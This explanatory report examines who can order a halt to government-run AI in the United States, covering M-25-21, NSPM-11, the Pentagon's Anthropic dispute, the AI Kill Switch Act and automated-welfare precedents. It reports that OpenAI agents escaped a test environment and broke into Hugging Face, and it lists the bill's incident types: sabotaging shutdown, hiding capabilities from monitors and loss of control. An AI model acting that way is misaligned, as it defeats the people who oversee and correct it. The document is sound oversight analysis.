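# Who can halt a government-run AI system, and how that authority is protected from pressure

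## What it takes to halt an AI system that the government runs

A government-run AI system is one that a public body operates or directs, whether it built the system, bought it or rents it from a company. In the United States, 56 federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, slightly more than double the 2024 count, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The true number is higher because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt from reporting.

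A regulator can order a private company to stop when its product proves dangerous, and can fine it or take away its licence if it refuses, but a government that runs its own system has to stop itself. The operator is the agency, laboratory or contractor that runs the system and answers for its output. It usually wants the system to keep running, and often also judges whether the system is safe. Stop authority is the recognised power to order the suspension, narrowing or shutdown of a system. If someone inside the operator holds that power, they have to use it despite pressure from colleagues, deadlines and sometimes a minister's promise.

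Current American policy creates this conflict. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of an AI use, and encouraged them to choose officials who answer for that use's mission outcome. There is a case for this, since an official responsible for the result knows the work and can act quickly, but the same official misses the target if the system is shut down.

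The difficulty of getting one government agency to control another predates AI. *Can the government regulate itself?* (Wilson and Rachal 1977) examined how well even efficient and responsive agencies can change another agency's behaviour, and reached a pessimistic conclusion. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro 2015) later developed a testable theory of the problem. A firm obeys a rule when obeying costs less than the penalty it expects for breaking it. Obeying costs a public agency more, because it must win the money through politics, whereas a firm can often raise its prices. The agency also expects a smaller penalty, because regulators hesitate to punish fellow public servants and because courts and legislatures grant agencies relief more often. Fines fall on the same public that the regulator serves, and closure is rarely a credible threat. The Environmental Protection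 Agency, for example, could hardly put the US Navy out of business.

The records fit the theory, though unevenly. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) covers more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities. Public power plants and hospitals were on average 9 percent more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Air Act. When they did, they were 20 percent less likely to be fined, but only 1 percent less likely to receive any punitive sanction. Konisky warned against reading this as a simple argument for privatisation.

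A stop order avoids some of the weakness of a fine because it works regardless of who pays the agency's bills, but it is still subject to politics. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of administrative and court disputes over environmental law at its Tellico Dam and then, as Konisky and Teodoro recount, obtained an exemption through legislation. All of these cases had a separate regulator. Most government AI has none, so the pollution figures probably understate the difficulty of halting it.

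### Four kinds of system

How hard a halt is depends a good deal on what the system does and who can see it doing it.

Tools that help decide benefits or enforcement cases are the most visible. Vought classes an AI use as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, and presumes that this includes determining eligibility for benefits, detecting benefit fraud and identifying criminal suspects. Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses for 2025, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. An agency must discontinue any high-impact use that does not meet the minimum safeguards. Apart from these rules, people harmed by these tools tend to find out, because a payment fails to arrive, and they can complain.

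Military and intelligence systems lack that advantage, and most fall outside these rules, which do not cover AI that is part of a national security system. Even members of Congress have trouble getting information about these systems. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reported that in October 2026 the ranking members of two House committees had to request a closed-door briefing on AI that informs military operations, including its vendor contracts and document retention. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the Pentagon's new AI strategy, argues that the strategy lets officials negotiate away oversight that had been a baseline requirement, while retirements and layoffs reduce the staff who would have to judge each exception.

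AI computing at the national laboratories is a third kind. The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade and reached its first anniversary in November 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Contractors run most of the laboratories for the government, and the legal definition of "agency" that Vought uses excludes government-owned, contractor-operated facilities, including laboratories that do national defence research. The policy also largely excludes basic and applied research. A powerful system could therefore run on public machines, for public purposes, without being subject to the civilian rule on discontinuing unsafe AI.

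The last kind is a hypothetical central government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every intellectual task. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) works out what safeguards such a project would need, without taking a position on whether it is likely or wise. Others, including Adam Thierer in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), oppose moving in this direction at all. The conflict of interest would be purest in such a project, because the state would develop, use and judge a system that might do serious harm before anyone outside had heard of it.

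### The five steps of a halt

In his April 2026 commentary *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, Arthur Sidney, an attorney and former congressional chief of staff, argues that federal AI policy covers fairness and transparency well but says very little about who may pause or override a system once people rely on it. He wants agencies to establish explicit override rights, keep records of who approved a system and who chose to keep relying on it, and sign contracts that preserve access to logs and the right to intervene. A tool that passes legal review and procurement can, months later, no longer fit the assumptions under which it was approved.

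To halt an AI system, someone must notice the fault, someone must hear of it, someone must order the stop, someone must carry it out, and someone must decide whether and when the system runs again. Naming a person with the right to stop the system is necessary, but it covers only the order.

An invented case shows how these depend on each other. Suppose a benefits agency leases a system that scores disability claims and freezes payment on those it rates as probable fraud. In March the supplier updates the model, and the system starts flagging people who have recently moved.

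If a fraud-detection model wrongly freezes payments to people who move house, a caseworker who reads the files would spot the pattern within days. If the agency has cut its caseworkers, the payments stay frozen and the errors appear on the dashboard as a rise in detected fraud. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop is "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas would have AI agents do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the network. These measures may well catch an intrusion, but they are less likely to catch a model that works exactly as configured and makes this kind of error.

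Suppose a caseworker does see it and tells a supervisor whose appraisal depends on the number of cases closed. The supervisor may not pass the report on. The supplier also knows that it changed the model, and here federal contracting has improved. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a clause issued in the autumn of 2026 by the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. The clause gives a contractor seven calendar days to tell the government of a material change that weakens guardrails, increases bias or degrades performance. This duty helps only with changes that the supplier recognises as harmful, and the supplier in the example believes it has shipped an improvement.

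A programme director who receives a warning about an AI system may not have clear authority to stop it. The lawyers may call it a procurement matter, procurement may refer it to the chief information officer, and that office may want a technical finding first. Sidney asks for override rights in advance because of this kind of internal delay. The new contract clause reserves the government's right to suspend use of a language model "at any time", but does not specify which official may invoke it. Vought's policy makes agencies and their chief AI officers share responsibility for ending non-compliant uses, but does not assign one person to give the order.

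After the order is signed, someone still has to shut the system down. In the example, the model runs on the supplier's computers, so the agency's technicians can close their own screens but cannot stop the overnight run. The payment office has already received that night's list of freezes. No one has maintained a manual process, so a full shutdown would leave every new claim undecided. In an interview on AI and governance, Sidney said that an institution needs both the legal authority and the practical power to act, and that very few have ever stopped an AI system they had bought.

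Dependence on suppliers is growing in the laboratories too. Technology companies have put $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits into the Genesis Mission's consortium, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. A supplier may also limit how its products are used. When the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its model for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the department designated the company a "supply chain" risk. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, treat this as a sign that procurement contracts now settle questions of public policy. After the designation, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's software, GovExec reported. A sweeping stop order is therefore possible when the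 political leadership wants one, but halting a system against the leadership's wishes is harder.

The step that fails is usually the last one, restart authority, which is the power to decide that a halted system may run again. For example, the benefits system might be halted on a Monday. By Thursday, newspapers are reporting the backlog, and a deputy secretary who never saw the caseworker's note orders the system back on with the fault still in it. All four earlier steps worked, but they protected claimants for only three days. The wording of the purchasing clause also affects restarts. The June version allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", and the final version dropped those words. This change gave the government more freedom to suspend a system, but it also removed the only phrase that tied a restart to a repair.

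Some of the five failures are easier to detect from outside than others. A refused order or a hasty restart leaves a record that an auditor can find. If nobody notices the problem, or a warning gets no further than a supervisor, there is no refused order for an auditor to find, and the agency can truthfully say that nobody asked it to stop the system.

### Advice, command and insulation

An overseer with binding power can give an order that the operator must obey. An overseer with advisory power can only recommend, and the operator may refuse if it follows a set procedure, such as replying in writing with reasons. Advice can be more effective than it sounds if the refusal is public and someone will remember it after an accident, but it has very little effect if the exchange stays private. Binding power, however, gives the operator and its political allies a strong reason to capture or remove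 the person who holds it.

Insulation means the rules that protect an overseer from the people it oversees. The first concern is appointment, because a director of the benefits programme who picks the reviewer can pick someone agreeable. A fixed term that outlasts the director's own makes it harder for the director to wait for a difficult reviewer to leave. Rules on dismissal determine whether a superior can remove the reviewer at will or only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty. These rules offer little protection if the operator can instead cut the reviewer's budget until no staff remain to carry out reviews. Access is the right to see logs and test results and speak to staff without asking permission each time. Publicity is the right to publish findings, or at least report them to the legislature, so that others know if an operator ignores them.

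An overseer can be strong on one of these and weak on the others. Vought requires an independent review of each high-impact use before an official accepts its risk, but defines the reviewer as someone "within the agency who has not been involved in the development". This separates the reviewer from the people who built the system, but not from those who want it to run.

### Three American precedents

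The United States has tried several ways of overseeing dangerous or wasteful work that the government itself carries out. Two of the three most useful come from nuclear work. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. That warning is fair for comparisons between technologies, but the comparison here covers only which officials may order others to stop and what happens to them after they do.

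The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, reviews safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites but cannot order a site to stop work. It sends recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, who must answer in writing but may reject them.

Inspectors general work inside federal agencies, audit and investigate them, and report to the agency head and to Congress. They cannot order an agency to halt or change a programme.

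In the national laboratories, stop-work rules let any worker halt a task they believe is dangerous, without punishment. The rules do not let a worker halt the whole programme, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes the same limit for such rights in AI work, where a contractor could refuse a duty but could not halt a whole project.

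## Who holds the power to stop government AI today

In the United States, who may stop a government-run AI system depends on whether a civilian agency, a military command, an intelligence service or a national laboratory operates it. The military and intelligence rules have been changing since June 2026. In nearly every case, though, the power belongs to someone inside the organization that runs the system.

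### Civilian agencies

Vought's memorandum, M-25-21, is the main rule for civilian agencies. It remains current. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, uses it as a model for new rules on national security systems.

The strictest duties apply to high-impact AI. Besides benefits and policing tools, the uses Vought presumes to be high-impact include safety functions in critical infrastructure, vehicles and robots that could injure people, medical diagnosis, the blocking of protected speech, and decisions to hire or dismiss federal staff. Putting a person in the loop does not by itself remove a use from the category. An official who thinks a listed use does not belong there must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can disagree and apply the full rules at any time. About one in eight of the uses agencies reported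 for 2025 is in the category, so the duty to discontinue does not apply to most civilian AI.

Before a high-impact system goes live, the agency must test it in a way that reflects real use. If the supplier withholds the code and data, staff may test the service by querying it and observing its outputs. The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, expected benefit, data quality, cost, and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. The internal reviewer comments on the assessment, and an official signs it to accept the risk. After launch, the agency has to monitor the system, train the people who use it and, where appropriate, offer those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

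Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place, and they must discontinue any use that still falls short. That duty is the closest thing civilian agencies have to a standing stop order, but it applies when safeguards are missing, not when a system causes harm. In the earlier example, if the benefits agency had tested its fraud model, signed the assessment and set up monitoring, it would have been compliant on the day the supplier's faulty update arrived. It would then have had to apply "appropriate mitigations", which could mean a shutdown or just a note to caseworkers. The memorandum also calls for a fail-safe that limits significant harm, but only when practicable.

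The chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system. To do so, the officer must find in writing either that the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or that it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The more an agency depends on a system, the easier the second finding is to make. A waiver can therefore let an agency restart a use it had to discontinue, with the safeguard still missing. The same officer must also promote AI adoption across the agency.

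The chief AI officer cannot delegate the decision to grant a waiver, must recertify each waiver every year, and must report it to the White House budget office within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary of its waivers or state that none are in effect. But no one outside the agency has to approve a waiver. Small, short pilot programmes do not need one if the chief AI officer certifies them.

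Agencies can also stop an AI system by withdrawing its security authorisation, a power that predates the AI rules. A federal information system needs this authorisation to operate, and M-25-21 leaves that process in place alongside its own. The responsible official can withdraw it regardless of what the programme director thinks of the system's accuracy. However, officials use this power mainly for security and privacy risks, so they may not use it against a model that is secure but freezes the wrong payments.

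### Weapons

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires controls with clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions on and off. The power to deactivate a weapon therefore starts with its operator and the operator's commander.

Even so, people cannot always interrupt an attack. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some of these weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning that a person can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. People control the others mostly before launch. The design must keep engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and the weapon must break off or request more input if it cannot stay within those limits.

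Three senior defense officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The main exceptions are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attack, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or missions requires a new approval, a stricter requirement than any in the civilian rules.

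These officials decide whether to approve a weapon, but the directive contains no procedure for withdrawing an approval. It also does not specify who decides whether a weapon that an operator has switched off may return to service. In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. Everyone involved in these decisions works for the department seeking the weapon.

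The directive also leaves out much military AI, including cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. Software that sorts intelligence or proposes targets to a human planner may fall outside the directive, even though such software can influence who gets attacked. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close part of this gap by treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports concern among congressional Democrats that the administration will use a revision of the directive to weaken safety protocols and human input.

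That revision is overdue. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the last update to January 2023. NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days from 5 June 2026, until 3 September, to issue a new version, and ordered a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending. The 2023 text appears to be the latest public version, so it is the best guide to who can deactivate a weapon today.

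Congress may address some of this in law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require methods for "intervention or termination", fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how a system selected its targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also write the existing review process into statute, so a defence secretary could not abolish it with a new directive. It would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave it without the staff to do this work.

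### Intelligence and other national security systems

For national security AI that is not a weapon, the main rule was National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024. A companion framework banned some uses and set minimum safeguards for high-impact ones. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance, including the framework, on 5 June 2026. The privacy group EPIC objected within days. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the new text gives only lip service to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

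Trump ordered the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director to issue a governance policy within 90 days to replace the old framework, and announced a classified annex on the same timetable. The policy should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". M-25-21 currently exempts the intelligence agencies from its high-impact safeguards, including the duty to discontinue. A policy that closely matched the civilian safeguards would impose that duty on them, while a looser one would leave the decision to stop a system with each agency head.

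NSPM-11 requires national security AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". It states generally that commanders, directors and agency heads remain responsible, but does not specify who decides when action is needed.

The memorandum is much more exact about ending suppliers' contracts. Agency heads must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, as far as the law permits. They may grant exceptions for up to a year, but must report each one in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days. An agency that keeps using a system that has misbehaved doesn't have to file such a report under the memorandum.

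The director of the National Security Agency also has a role, as National Manager for national security systems. But the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* describes that role as part of cybersecurity governance, and a model that gives analysts bad answers without having been hacked is a different kind of problem.

### The Genesis Mission

M-25-21 leaves out most AI work at the national laboratories. NSPM-11 directs the Secretary of Energy to use the Genesis Mission to develop AI for national security missions. Work that ends up in a national security system should therefore come under whatever policy replaces the Biden framework, but open scientific work would not.

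The Secretary of Energy has the clearest power to halt the Mission, but is also responsible for its success. A contractor can switch off the machines in the laboratory it runs, but its contract is with the Department of Energy.

No outside safety body clearly has jurisdiction over the computing. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board might have grounds to examine AI that controlled a process in a nuclear facility, but a large training run in a computing hall is not a nuclear hazard, even if the resulting model is dangerous. The department's inspector general can investigate the Mission but cannot stop it.

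### Carrying out the order

A technician told to "stop the system" could take that to mean any of several actions, which differ in speed, side effects and how easy they are to undo.

The mildest measure is to revoke accounts. An administrator can do this in minutes, for one user or for everyone, usually without the supplier's help. But a payment system or scheduled job may call the model with its own credentials, and an AI agent may already have access to other systems. This automated work continues after staff lose their access unless the administrator also finds and cancels those credentials.

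Stopping inference, the running of a trained model to produce output, goes further because it cuts off answers to every account. The order has to reach whoever controls the servers. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, remain in storage, so the operator can bring the system back quickly. This is convenient after a false alarm, but it also makes a hasty restart easy.

Cutting off an AI system's computing power does not depend on its software working properly, so it remains an option if the controls are faulty. It also shuts down other services on the same machines. A public body that rents its computing cannot do this itself and has to ask the cloud company. A copy of the model in another data centre would keep running.

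Operators also need a fallback. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a July bill, lists steps short of a full shutdown: slowing the model down, limiting its computing power, disabling a single capability, or moving the work to a backup system or an earlier version. An earlier version would have suited the benefits agency, whose model worked until the March update, but only if someone had kept that version and checked that it still ran. Where no earlier version is safe, staff have to do the work by hand, if they still can.

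None of these measures reverses what the system has done, so someone at the benefits agency would still have to recall the freezes already sent out. In some settings a human order would come too late, and M-25-21 allows for cases where a safety mechanism must act automatically.

### When the supplier holds part of the switch

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over the company's usage limits for its model, Claude, is the best-documented test of who controls a model that the government uses but did not build. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reconstructs the events from the later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept them, and the company refused on the 26th. On 3 March he formally found that Claude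 presented a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days.

Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility into Claude and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Newsday reported that, according to the filing, the company cannot manipulate the model inside classified military networks. At a hearing in the company's parallel case in California, the government's lawyer did not dispute this but argued that Anthropic might tamper with future software updates, S&P Global reported.

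The two courts reached different results under different laws. In August the California judge ruled that the designation challenged there was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the Washington court upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one, under a 2018 procurement security law. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform certain national security functions (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

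The arguments in both cases suggest that control depends on where the model runs. If the government has installed it on its own closed network, the government decides whether it keeps running. The supplier can influence the model only through the next version and through what it has already trained the model to refuse. If an agency reaches the model through the supplier's servers, as in the benefits example, the supplier can cut off the service at any moment, while the agency can only stop using it.

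The Pentagon had the authority to stop using Claude, but doing so was difficult. Until shortly before the dispute, Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*. Claude was also part of Maven, the command software that the military was using in its Iran campaign. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* found that replacing a model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who have come to rely on it takes much longer. The Pentagon therefore allowed up to six months for Claude's removal, even though it had formally found the model to be a national security risk.

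The Pentagon has since come to rely on more AI suppliers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records agreements in May with eight AI companies to put their products on classified networks. With several models available, dropping one is less disruptive, which should make officials more willing to act on a fault in a single product. Having several models helps little if the problem is what the AI is used for, because another model can take over the same task within minutes.

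NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. One good reason for this rule is that a private firm able to switch off military software during an operation would hold a power that no voter gave it, and an enemy who broke into the firm might gain the same power. Another is that suppliers are poor safety overseers, since they have sales to protect and cannot see how their product performs on a classified network. But the rule also removes one of the few parties outside the chain of command that could have stopped such a system, and NSPM-11 does not replace it with an independent official.

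### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 because OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill will lapse if the current Congress ends in January 2027 without passing it, but it answers several questions that the existing rules leave open.

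The bill would give the power to order a stop to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary could use it only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
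- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

All four exclude events during red-teaming, which is adversarial testing in a controlled environment, or during "other structured testing". It is therefore unclear whether the bill covers the incident that inspired it, because OpenAI's agents were being tested when they got out. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied.

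Companies would have to maintain the technical means to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. After an order, the company must act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the system stays off in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

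The bill barely addresses restarts. A company can challenge the order, but the bill sets no test for deciding that the fault is gone and assigns no official to apply one. Presumably the Secretary would lift the order when satisfied, but the bill does nothing to protect that judgment from pressure by a company or a president who wants a quick restart.

The bill would not cover most systems that the government operates. To count as a covered entity, an organisation must operate the technology, offer it to third parties, and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year. The computing used to develop the technology must also have cost more than $100 million. An agency or laboratory that built a powerful model for its own work would meet the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold. A separate exemption covers anyone who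 operates a system, or offers it to others, only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026), a press account on Lieu's website, describes the bill's target as private companies.

The bill would affect some government systems indirectly, because an order to a company that meets the revenue test would also cut off any agency that rents a model from it. The benefits agency's fraud model would probably still not be affected. It is unlikely to have cost $100 million to develop, and wrongly frozen payments do not fit any of the four incidents unless the losses become enormous.

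On classified networks, the bill would conflict with NSPM-11. The bill would require a company to keep the ability to shut its model down, while the memorandum forbids national security agencies to depend on a model that a company can disable. A statute prevails over a presidential memorandum, but the bill has no defence exception and does not indicate how its drafters would resolve the conflict. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the scheme would rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. The scheme would also rely on the military's cooperation for models inside military networks.

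The Secretary would have to update the definitions by rule every year and consider whether to cover organisations whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security. In theory, a future Secretary could use this to bring in more of the government's suppliers, or even a public body, though the exemption for non-commercial use would still be an obstacle. If a government department were covered, one cabinet secretary would be giving orders to another, and could fine a department that spends public money. If the two disagreed, the President, who can dismiss both, would decide.

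### Europe and Australia

The European Union's AI Act places duties directly on public bodies that use high-risk systems, such as AI for deciding who is eligible for public assistance. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system, a public body using it must suspend it if there is reason to believe that it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The trigger is a risk of harm, whereas under M-25-21 it is missing safeguards. The public body must also inform the supplier and the national market surveillance authority, a separate body that can order corrective action or take the product off the market. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them, with a stop button or something similar. But it does not apply to AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, the same large gap as in the American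 civilian rules.

The Australian Government's *Statement 41* sets out how agencies must shut down a government system. They must disable the computing resources dedicated to the system and then securely decommission or repurpose them, which includes wiping servers and storage and ending cloud services so that no data remains. They must also keep the compliance records for later audits. This procedure is meant for retiring a system and is poorly suited to an emergency. An agency that followed it exactly would make a hasty restart very difficult, but it could also erase much of the evidence about the fault. The American bill instead requires a company to preserve the weights and operating data after a stop so that investigators can find out what went wrong.

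## How automated government systems have been stopped in practice

Most of the evidence on how governments halt their own automated systems comes from tools for calculating debts, matching records and sorting applications, which were usually much simpler than today's AI models. In five well-documented cases from Australia, the United States, the Netherlands and Britain, no independent safety official ordered the halt. Lawsuits led to most of the halts. Australia stopped its system five years after lawyers first advised that the method was unlawful.

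### Robodebt and MiDAS

Robodebt recovered welfare overpayments for the Australian government by comparing the income people had reported with tax office records. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records showed annual earnings, so the scheme spread the annual figure evenly over the year, a method called income averaging. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and was then unemployed for six months, averaging would show A$1,000 for every fortnight, and the benefits they had correctly received while unemployed would look like an overpayment.

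The Department of Human Services set out the idea in June 2014 without identifying any legal obstacle, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. The Department of Social Services sought legal advice separately, and the lawyers correctly warned in writing that November that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The royal commission that later investigated Robodebt found no evidence that this advice reached Human Services at the time, so the department, which was developing the scheme, apparently did not know about the warning when the pilot began in April 2015.

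Later warnings were more obvious. Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, yet the government kept the scheme running for almost three more years. The commission heard evidence that bureaucrats had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality, The New Daily (2023) reported. Money may explain part of the delay. The cabinet had adopted Robodebt as a Budget measure, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, so ending it meant giving up expected savings.

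The Australian government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019. By then it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Labor government that took office in 2022, refers to more than 500,000 victims. That figure may include people who received a debt notice but never paid.

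Politicians disagree about who ended Robodebt. Stuart Robert, then minister for government services, says he worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme, according to RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*. The Labor statement says the scheme ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. Both accounts may be partly right, since ministers could order the halt but the litigation made it much harder to put off. The royal commission began in August 2022, so it helped explain the failure but played no part in stopping the scheme.

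Michigan's unemployment agency had a similar problem with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for discrepancies in what claimants and employers reported and could find someone guilty of fraud without a person checking. It flagged 53,633 cases between October 2013 and August 2015. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

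The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 more cases. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5 percent of the cases it had reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If that rate held for the rest, MiDAS made about 34,000 false findings in all. Michigan Building Trades' *Hello?* (2020) puts the number of people falsely accused at up to 40,000. Many faced demands for tens of thousands of dollars because the state charged quadruple penalties. The agency garnished wages and seized tax refunds to collect the money.

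Agency records show that officials should have known about a data problem more than a year before August 2015, Government Technology reported. Appeal results were another warning sign. The state's auditor general found that only 8 percent of appeals upheld the computer's fraud finding, while 64 percent ended in dismissal, according to the Associated Press (2017). But each appeal decided only one person's claim, and the software kept running. The appeals backlog, which peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, was a weaker warning sign because it had started growing before MiDAS launched, FOX 17 (2016) reported. A lawyer for claimants thought that many people never realised they could appeal, according to News Sniffer's *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud*.

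The agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, a year in which claimants filed several lawsuits. It kept the software but required a person to verify each finding. The auditor's findings came out in 2016, too late to cause the halt. In January 2017 the Associated Press reported that the governor would soon sign a law against basing fraud findings solely on computer-identified discrepancies. Under such a law, a future director could not simply return to full automation when staff ran short.

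### SyRI and the British visa tool

A Dutch court ended SyRI (System Risk Indication), which the government used to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Officials at the social affairs ministry devised it in 2014, and four local authorities used it to draw up lists of suspects, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020).

The lawsuit against SyRI dates from 2018, judging by the court's file number. Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, submitted a brief warning of threats to the human rights of the poorest, according to the American Society of International Law. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention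 on Human Rights*, 2020). Alston said it was one of the first times a court anywhere had stopped such use of digital technology in welfare (Scoop, *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts*, 2020).

The ruling concerned the law that authorised SyRI, so the ministry could not fix the problem by adjusting the software. The ruling did not depend on how many people SyRI had wrongly accused, which remains unknown.

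The British Home Office gave up its visa "streaming tool", which gave each application a colour rating, before a judge could rule on it. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, argued that applicants whose nationality was on a secret list of suspect nationalities were more likely to get a red rating, which meant extra scrutiny and a lower chance of success, HuffPost UK reported. According to its lawyers at Monckton Chambers (2020), the charity also described a feedback loop in which a red rating made refusal more likely, and the Home Office then used the high refusal rate to justify keeping that nationality on the list.

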